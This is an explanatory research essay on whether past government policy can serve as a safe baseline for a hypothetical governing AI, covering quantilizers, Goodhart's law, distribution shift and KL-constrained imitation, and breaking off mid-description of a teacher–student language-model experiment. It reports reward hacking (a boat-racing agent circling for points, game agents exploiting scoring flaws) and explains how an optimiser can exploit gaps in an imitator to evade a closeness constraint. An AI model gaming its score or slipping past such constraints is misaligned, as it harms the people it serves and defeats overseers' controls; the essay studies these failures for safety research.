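# Historical policy as a baseline for a governing AI in a world transformed by superintelligence

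## Why past policy is proposed as a safe baseline, and what could change

A governing AI is an AI system with lasting authority over the policy of a whole society, and none exists yet. One proposal for keeping such a system safe is to hold it close to what human governments have typically done, so that its taxes, laws and emergency responses stay within the range that past governments chose. The proposal is a response to a known problem in AI safety, that nobody can write down exactly what a society values and a very capable system that pursues a nearly right description may do great harm. But past governments made their policies for societies without advanced AI, cheap cognitive labour or the technologies that these would bring, so a policy that was safe then may not be safe in a world transformed by superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field).

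### A slightly wrong measure of value

Suppose a governing AI scores policies by average income. The measure is reasonable, and most policies that raise it help people. But average income also rises when the poorest people are no longer counted, and a system that searches widely enough for a high score will find policies that remove them.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem a mathematical form. In its simplest model, the world has a finite set of possible states, and people and the AI each assign every state a value between 0 and 1. The AI's trainers can guarantee only that the two sets of values disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. The AI then optimises by shifting probability towards the states it values most, and with enough power it brings about the state it ranks highest. Its values count as catastrophic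 if this process always drives the expected human value down to the lowest level available. The paper proves that if people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the trainers' check as soon as β is large enough to allow disagreement on one state.

Their illustration is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which makes four possible settings. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains running straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which only one train turns, and 0 to the setting in which both turn and crash. An AI can match the first three values exactly but value the crash at 1, and so choose it. With ten switches and 1,024 settings, an AI that agreed with people on 99.9 per cent of them could still pick the worst. The result establishes that such values can pass a check, but not how often training would produce them. More error is tolerable when people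 regard many states as perfect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, had already analysed a related case, in which the goal omits some of the things people care about. They found conditions under which, in a world of limited resources, endless pursuit of any such goal pushes overall welfare arbitrarily low.

The danger in these models comes from competence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes causes catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour stays safe. The paper describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. If the agent did nothing, the grid would stay as its human managers run it, and if it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. Finding an extreme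 strategy that scores well and does serious damage takes great skill. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes the results valuable as well as safe.

The comparison only partly applies to government. A random decree from a body that commands an army and a treasury could do immediate harm, so a cautious governing AI needs something better than random behaviour to stay close to. Typical human policy is the natural candidate.

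### Choosing from what governments have done

In 2016 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed a design for limiting optimisation in this way. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting the actions by how likely a human is to take them. Taylor's design, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, whereas a maximiser would take the action with the best expected score.

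*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives an everyday version: in a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe. If the bad apple is instead a wax one in a heap of a hundred, a shopper who takes the shiniest apple gets the wax one. A shopper who picks at random from the whole heap gets it one time in a hundred. One who picks at random from the ten shiniest gets it one time in ten, but can otherwise expect better fruit than the shopper who picks from the whole heap. Picking at random from the top tenth can multiply the risk by ten at most.

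A historical baseline is a base distribution estimated from the recorded policies of past governments. For a country in recession, it might give a high probability to cutting interest rates and to extra public spending, a low one to price controls, and almost none to abolishing money. A governing AI that worked as a quantilizer would rank these options by its imperfect measure of welfare and draw from, say, the top tenth. The hope is that it would govern somewhat better than governments usually do, with few surprises. MIRI warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and the record of past policy is one possible source.

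The simplest argument for using past policy as a baseline is that governments have already tried these policies, their side effects had time to appear, and most of the societies survived. This gives limited assurance because the record includes famines, wars and the expulsion of whole populations. Any accurate historical baseline therefore gives removing the poor a small probability, and a quantilizer that scores policies by average income may well rank it near the top. Societies destroyed by their own policies also left fewer documents, so the record underrepresents them. Survival shows only that the common policies did not end human society under the conditions of their time.

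Another argument for using past policy as a baseline is that it can protect values nobody recorded. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that the places people live in already reflect what they want. In its example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still whole, so the robot can infer that she cares about it. The researchers built an algorithm that draws such inferences and tested it in small simulated rooms. The robot walked around the vase, and in another room it inferred from a basket of apples, without instructions, that it should pick more. These were proofs of concept, in which the researchers supplied the workings of each room and the features that mattered. Still, the reasoning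 extends readily to government. Old laws and budgets are full of exemptions, delays and rights of appeal that protect things no short list of national goals would mention, and an AI that stays near past policy keeps many of those protections without having to understand them.

A milder version of the idea is already in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks Claude in its constitution to keep "a strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior". It does so because, among other reasons, Claude often has limited context, its errors can repeat across many conversations, and a plausible chain of reasoning can end in a harmful conclusion. The last reason applies at least as strongly to a governing AI. But Anthropic ties the emphasis to present circumstances and accepts that rule-based thinking can generalise poorly to situations nobody anticipated.

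### Changed effects and missing coverage

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a rule and the conditions in which someone applies it. For a historical baseline, this means either that a familiar action has different consequences than before or that a situation arises that the record does not contain.

A policy can stay the same while its effects change, as happened on a small scale at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. It had no general limit on how many grant applications one researcher could file in a year, presumably because each took so much skilled work that few people filed many. In 2025 it capped each lead researcher at six a year, after AI tools made applications much easier to write. NIH (2025) reported evidence that the tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications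 in a single round. The old rule had been safe because applications were hard to write, a condition that nobody had needed to put into the rule. Past policy depends on unrecorded conditions, just as it reflects unrecorded values. The harm here was slight, since few researchers filed more than six applications a year and a short notice was enough to correct the problem, but a pension system or a constitution would be harder to repair.

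Voting rights for digital minds are an example of a question that historical policy doesn't cover. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine digital minds that each have one vote and can copy themselves quickly. Copies would probably vote like the original, so anyone who could pay for enough of them could outvote the human electorate. A democracy would then have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new persons, or accept that voting power goes to whoever can afford the copies. No government has faced that choice, so there is no record of how often governments picked each option.

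Shah and colleagues ran into a small version of the same problem. In one of their rooms, the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly take. The unbroken vase was therefore no evidence of what Alice wanted, and the robot broke it.

Changed effects are harder to notice than missing coverage, because the baseline still gives a high probability to an action that has become harmful, and the old frequencies look as reliable as before. Missing coverage may be obvious, but someone has to fill the gap by analogy or judgement, and safety then depends on how well they do it. The two problems can be hard to distinguish. Many rich countries support children whose parents fail to provide for them, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that this arrangement would quickly collapse if digital parents could create any number of children. One could call that an old policy with new effects, or a new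 kind of family for which no policy exists.

A quantilizer offers little protection in either case. Because it chooses at random from a familiar list, it limits the strangeness that the AI's own search would introduce, but it does nothing about strangeness from new technology or other people's AI systems.

### The transformed world

How safe past policy is as a baseline depends on how different the new conditions are. Bostrom and colleagues picture cheap, generally intelligent machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might quickly build better ones. New technologies would follow in medicine, energy, transport and other fields, and economic growth would speed up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. They assume this scenario and do not argue that it is likely. If it holds, they expect many customary assumptions in institutions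 and cultural norms to stop applying.

Consent is one of their examples. Law and morality allow many things to be done to a person who agrees to them, and this works tolerably well as long as persuasion has limits. If an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, the same rule would provide little of the protection it does now.

An old policy can also become too cautious when its effects change. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving every person on Earth an income of $40,000 a year, at a cost of 5 per cent of world output. That would require an economy 50 to 75 times the size of the 2017 economy, or about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has projected that output could double every year, or even every month, once machines reach human level,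 which would shorten the wait to six years or less. A baseline from poorer centuries would give such a payment a tiny probability because the world could not afford it then, even if it now could.

Researchers disagree about how much and how quickly AI will change the world. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence, says the change will be bigger than those brought by the printing press, the steam engine and electricity, and closer in scale to the evolution of the human species. It argues that solving the most urgent problems one at a time will not be enough when many huge ones arrive together. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that challenges would come much faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving little room for slow trial and error. By contrast, the Knight First Amendment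 Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* expects the large economic and social effects to come slowly, as they did with earlier technologies. If that is right, the case for a historical baseline is much stronger, because governments would have time to see old policies go wrong and add new ones to the record.

By late 2026 the change was well under way in intellectual work. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list results that AI systems had produced by then. One is a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Another is a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. AI systems had also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks,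 and had found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. On the report's conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI task was falling at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and a little under a thousand in ten, although more advanced systems might need much more computing power, which would offset part of the saving. Genewein and colleagues also judge that the automation of AI research has only just begun. Machines that replace almost all human labour, and growth many times faster than before, remained projections.

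A direct test is impossible because nobody has governed a society from a historical baseline and no society has yet been fully transformed by superintelligence, but existing evidence bears on parts of the question. Mathematical results on quantilizers show what happens to their guarantees when familiar actions start to have different effects. Theory and experiments on imitators, models that learn to predict what a trusted person or group would do next, bear on situations without precedent. Case histories show what happened to old rules when conditions changed. Field studies of states with income from sources other than their own people test the claim that states serve people because they need them, and economic models explore how abundant machine labour might affect wages and institutions. Statistical records provide rates of success and failure, but these depend on the reference class, the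 past cases a researcher treats as comparable to the new one.

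## Mathematical results on familiar actions with changed effects

The tenfold limit on the shopper's risk of a wax apple is one case of a theorem by Jessica Taylor, which covers any harm that an AI's score leaves out. The theorem is the main mathematical argument for drawing a governing AI's choices from a historical baseline, so it matters what the theorem still guarantees when the policies on the list stay the same but their effects change.

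### The limit and its proof

An action's hidden harm is the harm that the score leaves out. It can be any number from zero upwards, and nobody has to know it. Taylor proved that a q-quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of a random draw from the base distribution. MIRI gives the examples of drawing from the top 10 per cent, which does at most 10 times as much expected hidden harm as drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1 per cent, which does at most 100 times as much.

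The proof is short. Write p(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution, P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its hidden cost. The quantilizer drops everything outside the best-scoring fraction q and shares out the whole probability among the actions that remain, in their old proportions. Each of these becomes 1/q times as likely as before (or somewhat less, if it sits on the cut-off line), and every other action falls to zero. So:

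P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a, and therefore

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a).

Multiplying the first line by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the second. The costs must be nonnegative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

Guaranteeing a tighter limit on the expected cost for this much selection would require knowing something about the costs. If another method made one action more than 1/q times as likely as before, and all the hidden cost came from that action, the expected cost would also rise by a factor of more than 1/q. Among the methods that respect the limit, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score because it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the highest-scoring actions.

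These results describe an ideal quantilizer. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a researcher with a related proposal called training one an open problem.

### A thousand policies in two worlds

The proof uses no facts about the world, so it holds however the world changes. But c(a) is the harm that an action does when and where the AI takes it. The average on the right-hand side must therefore be an average of harms in the transformed world, and the historical record covers only harms from before the transformation.

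Suppose the baseline holds 1,000 equally likely policies with an average hidden harm of 0.02, and q is 0.1. The AI then draws at random from the hundred best-scoring policies, and its expected harm is at most 0.2. Now suppose technology changes the effects of ten policies so that each causes harm of 100, while the other 990 stay the same. The average rises to about 1.02 and the limit to about 10.2. If all ten rank in the top hundred, the AI has a one-in-ten chance of drawing one of them, and its expected harm is about 10.02, very close to the limit. Someone who calculated the limit from the historical average would still get 0.2.

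A larger or smaller q changes the size of the problem, but every limit in the table rises about 51-fold.

| Fraction q | Limit in the old world | Limit in the new world | Expected harm if the ten rank highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the baseline) | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 10.02 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 102 | 100 |

At q = 0.1, expected harm is about 500 times the old average. A factor of 51 comes from changes in the world, and a factor of nearly ten comes from the AI's selection, which is the only part the quantilizer's designers control.

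*Another view of quantilizers* (2016) is Taylor's later account of the method. It treats the score as an estimate of true value that tends to be accurate on average over the base distribution, and Taylor considers how to act if the errors fall in the worst possible places. The answer is a quantilizer that acts only if its guaranteed value is above zero, and otherwise does nothing. This test's weak point is its reliance on a figure for hidden harm. Suppose the top hundred policies have an average score of 3. With the old figure, the guarantee is 3 minus 0.2, so the AI acts. With the new figure, it is 3 minus 10.2, so the AI should do nothing, but it will still act if it takes its figure from historical records.

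The obvious remedy is to measure the average again, which means trying policies in the new world. That is slow and may be expensive. A government that tried 100 of the 1,000 policies would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting none of the dangerous ten, and would come away thinking that the old average still held. If it did meet one, it would have suffered a harm of 100 to find out. Simulation would be cheaper, if anyone had a simulator that was reliable about effects nobody had seen. (How well anyone can measure the harm rates of past policy, even for the old world, is a separate dispute about statistical records.)

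### Why the dangerous policies might rank high

The expected harm comes near the limit only if the ten policies rank in the top hundred. If their ranks were unrelated to their new effects, one of the ten would rank there on average, and the quantilizer would do no worse than a random draw. If the score reflected the new harm, all ten would rank low, expected harm would return to about 0.02, and the quantilizer would be far safer than copying the baseline.

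There is reason to expect the bad case, though, because a technology that makes a policy more powerful often enlarges both the effect that the score counts and the effect that it leaves out. For example, a public campaign urging people to retire later might persuade one worker in a hundred through posters and television, and an AI that scores policies by average income would rank it somewhere in the middle. If a persuasive AI spoke to each worker individually, nearly everyone might comply. Measured income would jump and the campaign would rise to the top of the ranking, but the score would leave out the lost years of retirement and the loss of people's ability to make up their own minds.

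In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general result that fits this pattern. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that the law's force depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. When the tail is long, pushing the measure up can push the goal down. In the example's old world, no policy had a large gap. In the new one, 99 per cent of policies are as before and the remaining 1 per cent give the gap a long tail, so an inspector who looked at typical policies would not notice the change.

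The number of policies that go wrong also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees a false reward in some states. In one of its examples, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to get a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. The paper's quantilizing agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1 per cent of states show a false reward, this agent's true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 0.06 lower than that of an agent that knew the true rewards. The limit rises to 0.19 when 1 per cent of states show a false reward and to 0.53 when 10 per cent do. These figures assume that truly good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state it likes, which no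 government can do. They also cap the loss at 1, whereas the harm of a policy has no obvious cap.

Everitt and colleagues found a further difficulty when the agent chooses among whole policies instead of states. Many policies may collect their reward from the same false state, and choosing among them at random then gives no protection. This could easily happen with a governing AI. Suppose that AI companies trade with one another at enormous volume, and the statistics office counts all of it as national income. Tax breaks, cheap electricity, relaxed planning rules and a dozen other familiar measures would then score well, so the top hundred policies would look varied but all depend on the same error. Everitt and colleagues designed a more careful agent that spreads its choices over policies with different sources of reward, but they say it needs too much data and computation for practical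 use.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project on cautious optimisation, adds that the best actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have a lot of data on true value. A historical baseline can avoid this problem only while its policies' effects stay the same, because each policy's record describes what it did in the past. There may be fifty years of data on the retirement campaign, for example, but none of it covers persuasive AI.

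### When copying or plain optimisation has the better guarantee

Taylor's theorem treats everything that the score leaves out as a cost. Policies also have benefits that no score counts, and Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens when both are possible. His framework, the robust reward problem, has four parts:

- a set of possible actions
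- an explicit reward, which is the score that the AI receives
- a range of possible implicit rewards, which cover everything the designer cares about but didn't write down
- a distribution of actions that people have demonstrated

True performance is the explicit reward plus the implicit one. Carey's only assumption about the demonstrations is that their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions has to show it in practice. For each strategy, Carey looks for the worst result consistent with this assumption.

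If implicit rewards can be very bad but never better than zero, a quantilizer guarantees its average explicit score minus k/q, and no other strategy can guarantee more. The best q still depends on k and the explicit scores. In the thousand-policy example, suppose the average explicit score is 1 over the whole list and 3 over the top hundred. With the old k of 0.02, the quantilizer guarantees 2.8, and an AI that copies the baseline guarantees 0.98. With the new k of 1.02, the quantilizer guarantees −7.2 and copying guarantees −0.02. Copying has the better guarantee once k exceeds about 0.22, well below its new value. So a government that suspected a change in effects but couldn't measure it would have reason to raise q towards 1 and give up most of the improvement it wanted from the AI.

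Carey shows that quantilizing is never the best choice if implicit losses are bounded but implicit benefits are not. The best guarantee then comes from either copying the demonstrations or taking the action with the highest score. Suppose the best policy in the example scores 4 and no policy can cause an implicit loss of more than 2. Taking the best policy then guarantees at least 2 overall. Few people would accept the assumption that losses are bounded for a governing AI, since some of its possible mistakes would be permanent.

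With neither a floor nor a ceiling, only copying has any guarantee, because a harmless average can conceal large effects that cancel out. For example, a small office that watches for new diseases costs money and adds nothing to measured income, so it ranks low. In a world where many people can engineer a virus, the same office might prevent a catastrophe, and its hidden benefit might offset the hidden harm of many other policies on the list. An AI that copies the baseline keeps the office as often as past governments did, while a quantilizer drops it and keeps the harmful policies. MIRI reports Taylor's related finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. This could well be true of many ordinary policies in a transformed world.

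It's hard to say which of these cases describes government. For a narrow task, such as setting a bus timetable, large unscored benefits are unlikely and Taylor's original assumption looks reasonable. For the whole policy of a society, effects with no lower or upper bound seem more accurate, and in that case the theory supports nothing more ambitious than copying past policy. Even the guarantee for copying depends on k, whose value has to come from the new world.

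Carey also ran experiments in three simple video-game environments with human demonstrations. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but was scored for moving right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. AIs that simply maximised the score exploited these flaws in all three games and performed badly by the true measure. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every game, but their results against plain copying were mixed. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than copying in the hopping task, while the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball, so in theory the quantilizers should have done best there.

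Carey points to two gaps between the theorem and the experiments. The AIs saw only samples from the base distribution, and they learned only an approximation of what an ideal quantilizer would do. A historical baseline would have both gaps, and far fewer samples than the 3,835 demonstrations of hopping. The games also had the same rules in the demonstrations and the test, so the experiments didn't test what happens when familiar actions have different effects.

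### Ten choices in a row

A government makes many decisions, and their consequences interact. If an AI makes ten choices in a row with q at 0.1, each choice can make an action ten times as likely as in the baseline, so the whole plan can become ten billion (10¹⁰) times as likely.

In the extreme case, a plan has ten steps, each of which one government in ten would take at that point, such as extending an emergency decree, postponing a local election or moving money from the courts to the police. If the steps are independent, one government in ten billion would take all ten. If each step also has the highest score when its turn comes, the quantilizer is certain to take all ten, even though no single step is rare in the historical record.

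Ranking whole plans instead of single steps would bring the factor back down to ten. But this requires a base distribution over whole plans, which is hard to estimate because history contains few complete thirty-year programmes. Ranking whole plans also leaves the AI little room to improve on past governments at each step. If the total factor of ten is split equally across ten choices, the AI can discard only about the worst-scoring fifth of the options each time. With a hundred choices, it can discard only about the worst 2 per cent.

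Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, showed that an extra assumption can give a tighter bound. She assumes that the total hidden cost is a sum of penalties, one for each moment, and that each penalty depends only on the condition of the world at that moment, not on how it got there. In the simplest case, a series of unrelated choices, the penalty for each choice is at most ten times its baseline. The total is therefore also at most ten times its baseline, rather than ten billion times, and this holds for any number of choices.

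When early choices affect later ones, Kosoy takes the share of time the world spends in each state under the AI's policy and divides it by the share under a reference policy. The AI weighs its score against the largest of these ratios, which gives it a reason to avoid states that the reference policy rarely leads to. With the usual discounting of the future, the best policy of this kind needs no memory of earlier events, and a computer can find it about as easily as it can solve an ordinary planning problem of the same size.

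The assumption rules out harm that comes from a combination of choices. An emergency decree may be tolerable while elections continue, and a postponed election may be tolerable while the courts still work. Designers could include combinations in the description of the world, so that "decree in force, no election, weak courts" is a condition with its own penalty. Past governments spent little time in that condition, and the AI would have a strong reason to avoid it. But the list of conditions grows quickly, since twenty laws that may each be in force or not already produce more than a million.

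Kosoy's result also assumes that we know how each action moves the world from one condition to another. When the effects of actions change, the time past governments spent in each condition no longer shows where the same policies would lead, so the reference figures have to come from a model of the new world.

### Who is changing the world

The case for quantilizers usually assumes that the AI itself is the source of danger. The discussion under Abram Demski's 2019 post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* states this assumption unusually clearly. Demski argues that uncertainty about human values largely fails to make it safe for an AI to optimise hard. In the discussion, a reader objects that most of the top-scoring actions might still be strange. The respondent answers that a draw from the base distribution is very likely to keep things familiar, at least if the quantilizer's own actions are the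 main potential source of distribution shift. That could be so if the quantilizer were the only powerful AI and nothing else could push the world into unfamiliar territory, but the respondent adds that these assumptions may not be entirely reasonable.

If they do hold, past policies in the thousand-policy example keep their past effects, the average harm stays at 0.02, and the limit of 0.2 is correct. The remaining danger is that the AI would seek out extreme actions, and quantilizing reduces that danger. The thread describes the failure of a measure at extreme values as a distribution shift that the AI causes by optimising hard, and a quantilizer directly addresses this kind of shift.

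In a transformed world, firms and other states would run their own AI systems alongside the governing AI, and private researchers would invent things that the government hadn't asked for. The average harm of the baseline can then rise from 0.02 to 1.02 even if the governing AI does nothing unusual, or nothing at all. Raising q doesn't help beyond a point, because even a perfect copy of past policy has the new average harm.

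The same limit applies to good actions. Suppose the new conditions call for a measure that past governments chose once in 10,000 cases, such as closing a whole industry within a week. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 will choose it at most once in 1,000 cases, even if it scores far above everything else. The policies with high base probabilities are slow ones, such as consultations and pilot schemes, which were safe partly because companies and rival states also moved slowly. A government that relied on the assumption would therefore need some way to slow the other actors down, or a separate emergency procedure that doesn't use the baseline. Either would need its own safety argument, because the theorem doesn't cover actions outside the list.

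The assumption might hold for a while in parts of government that technology reaches late. It could also fail unnoticed, because the governing AI's behaviour would look the same as before.

### What past data cannot supply

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem, called domain adaptation. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) ask when a rule learned in one setting will work in another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email that has to work for a new user. For a historical baseline, the cases would be policies in their circumstances, the labels would be "safe" and "harmful", and the rule would be whatever the AI had learned from the historical record for telling safe policies from harmful ones.

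Their simplest result is an upper limit on the rule's error rate in the new setting:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + difference in the mix of cases + difference in the labels.

The difference in the mix is twice the largest gap between an event's probabilities in the two settings. The difference in the labels is the average disagreement between the old and new correct answers, taken over the cases of whichever setting makes it smaller. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), which presents a close relative of this limit, calls the change in the mix "covariate shift" and the change in the labels "posterior drift", which is the statistical name for changed effects. A situation entirely absent from the record is an extreme change in the mix.

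Past data alone is enough to estimate only the error in the old setting. Estimating the difference in the mix requires cases from the new setting, though their outcomes need not be known yet, and no finite sample gives an accurate estimate for arbitrary distributions. Estimating the difference in the labels requires outcomes from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues expect the difference in the labels to be small in practice and concentrate on the mix. This is sensible for email, since users largely agree on what spam is, but in a society with new technology, people dispute how large that difference is.

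Suppose the rule "every policy on the list is safe" made no errors on the thousand policies in the old world. The list is the same in the new world, so the mix of policies hasn't changed, but ten of the 1,000 labels have. The limit is therefore 0 + 0 + 0.01, and the only nonzero term is the one that can't be calculated without outcomes from the new world.

Taylor's theorem then implies that if the rule errs on at most 1 per cent of the baseline in the new world, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 draws a harmful policy at most 10 per cent of the time. This bound does not reflect how bad the harmful policies are, because an error rate counts a small harm and a catastrophe equally.

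Ben-David and colleagues also prove a more practical version. It replaces the difference in the mix of cases with a narrower measure that counts only differences which could affect rules of the kind in use. Finite samples are enough to estimate this measure. A simple way to estimate a related measure is to train a program to tell old cases from new ones and see how often it fails. If it can hardly tell them apart, the two settings are close in the ways that could affect those rules. A governing AI could run this check on the petitions, budgets and emergencies that reach it, and get an early warning that its cases no longer resemble those in the record.

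The check would miss the retirement campaign, because the proposal could look the same on paper as it did in 1990. In the practical version, changed effects are included in a quantity called λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule of the kind in use can achieve across the old and new settings. If λ is large, no such rule works well in both settings, and training on the old one alone can't be expected to produce a good rule for the new one. Because λ includes the error in the new setting, it can't be calculated from historical data alone.

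Observing some outcomes in the new setting helps a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues show how to combine many old cases with a few new ones. The more weight the new cases get, the less the distance between the settings matters. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of texts, a suitable mixture did better than using only old cases, only new ones, or equal weights. A person can label a text in a minute, but the harm from a pension reform may take thirty years to appear, and by then the technology that caused it may have changed again.

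## Theory and experiments on imitating people where there is no precedent

An imitator trained to predict what officials would do next gives a probability for every possible response to any situation described to it, even one that no official has faced. A governing AI that used an imitator of past officials as its base distribution would therefore always have some guidance, whereas a list of past policies would offer none to a government whose voters have started to copy themselves. But where the training data contain no similar case, the probabilities are guesses, and an AI seeking a high score can exploit them.

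### Why a careful imitator cannot rule much out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, analysed an AI that pursues a score while staying close to an imitator. They measure closeness by KL divergence. If the AI takes action a with probability π(a) and the imitator gives it probability β(a), then:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/β(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and infinite if the AI ever takes an action to which the imitator assigns zero probability. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of a base distribution stays within about 2.3 nats of it, because it makes no action more than ten times as likely. Chatbot developers commonly apply a penalty of this kind when they train a language model to score well, to keep it close to the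 model that first learned to predict human text.

KL divergence depends on which policy comes first. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, so the imitator gives a decent probability to whatever people often do, but it may also give some probability to things they never do. For example, finance ministers might never cancel the whole national debt overnight, while an imitator gives that a probability of 1 in 1,000. This is a tiny error by the measure used in training. Yet an AI that copies the imitator exactly, and so cancels the debt one time in 1,000, has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the ministers.

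More careful prediction doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues work with Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers every hypothesis about human conduct that a computer program could express. Each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of its program in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The weight then rises or falls according to how well the hypothesis predicts the record. The imitator's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

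Every hypothesis about how governments behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E happens, and from then on predicts that officials will do whatever earns the AI a high score. If E has never happened, the two agree about every decision on record, so no number of records can favour one over the other. The twin has less weight only because it is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight, or about a millionth. About a millionth of the imitator's total weight is therefore on the prediction that officials will start maximising the AI's score when E happens.

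Someone who sampled from the imitator would almost never see this behaviour, but an optimiser will search for it because it scores well. Switching to it adds about 20 bits of divergence once, and continuing it adds almost none.

Theorem 1 in the paper turns this into a limit. If E is unprecedented and occurs at time t, then for any value v below the best achievable score there is a policy π that scores more than v and satisfies:

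KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

Here ξ is the imitator, and K is the length of the shortest program that computes the score U, the event E, or the product of v and the probability that the imitator gave to history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The divergence covers all the AI's decisions up to its planning horizon. With logarithms to base 2, it is in bits and the denominator is 1. In words, once something simple and new has happened, an AI can get nearly the highest possible score while staying within a fixed and possibly small distance of the imitator, however safe the imitated people are.

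For a governing AI, the terms on the right could well be small. A very short program can compute a score that adds up yearly income. The event "machines do more than half of all paid work" also has a short description, even though no archive contains such an event. The third term is harder to interpret, but any simple pattern in the imitator's past accuracy would shorten it.

The limit doesn't depend directly on the amount of training data. More data brings the imitator closer to real officials in familiar circumstances, but it affects the limit only because simple events have already occurred, leaving ones that take longer to describe. This happens extraordinarily slowly. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. The result concerns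 the very long run, so it gives no figure for any particular century. But it undercuts the hope that a state with a thousand years of archives is much safer here than one with a hundred.

A tight enough limit on the total would still block the switch. A single draw from the top tenth uses at most 3.3 bits, far less than the 20 needed for the switch, but seven such draws in a row can use about 23. The limit therefore has to cover the AI's whole period in office, which again leaves little room for improving on past governments.

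Other measures of closeness do worse. One is total variation distance, which measures differences in probability instead of ratios. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers limit this distance, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximise the score, even if the imitation is perfect.

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists near the imitator, but not that a given training method would find it. It also assumes, based on earlier work including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, that near-maximal scores on an imperfect measure tend to be bad for people.

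### A teacher that learned to stay silent

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real language model. They set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an openly available model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. The AI under training wrote the teacher's lines and earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate program rated the student's replies. A copy of Mixtral also served as the imitator. By design, the trained model's total divergence from Mixtral over one conversation could not exceed a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

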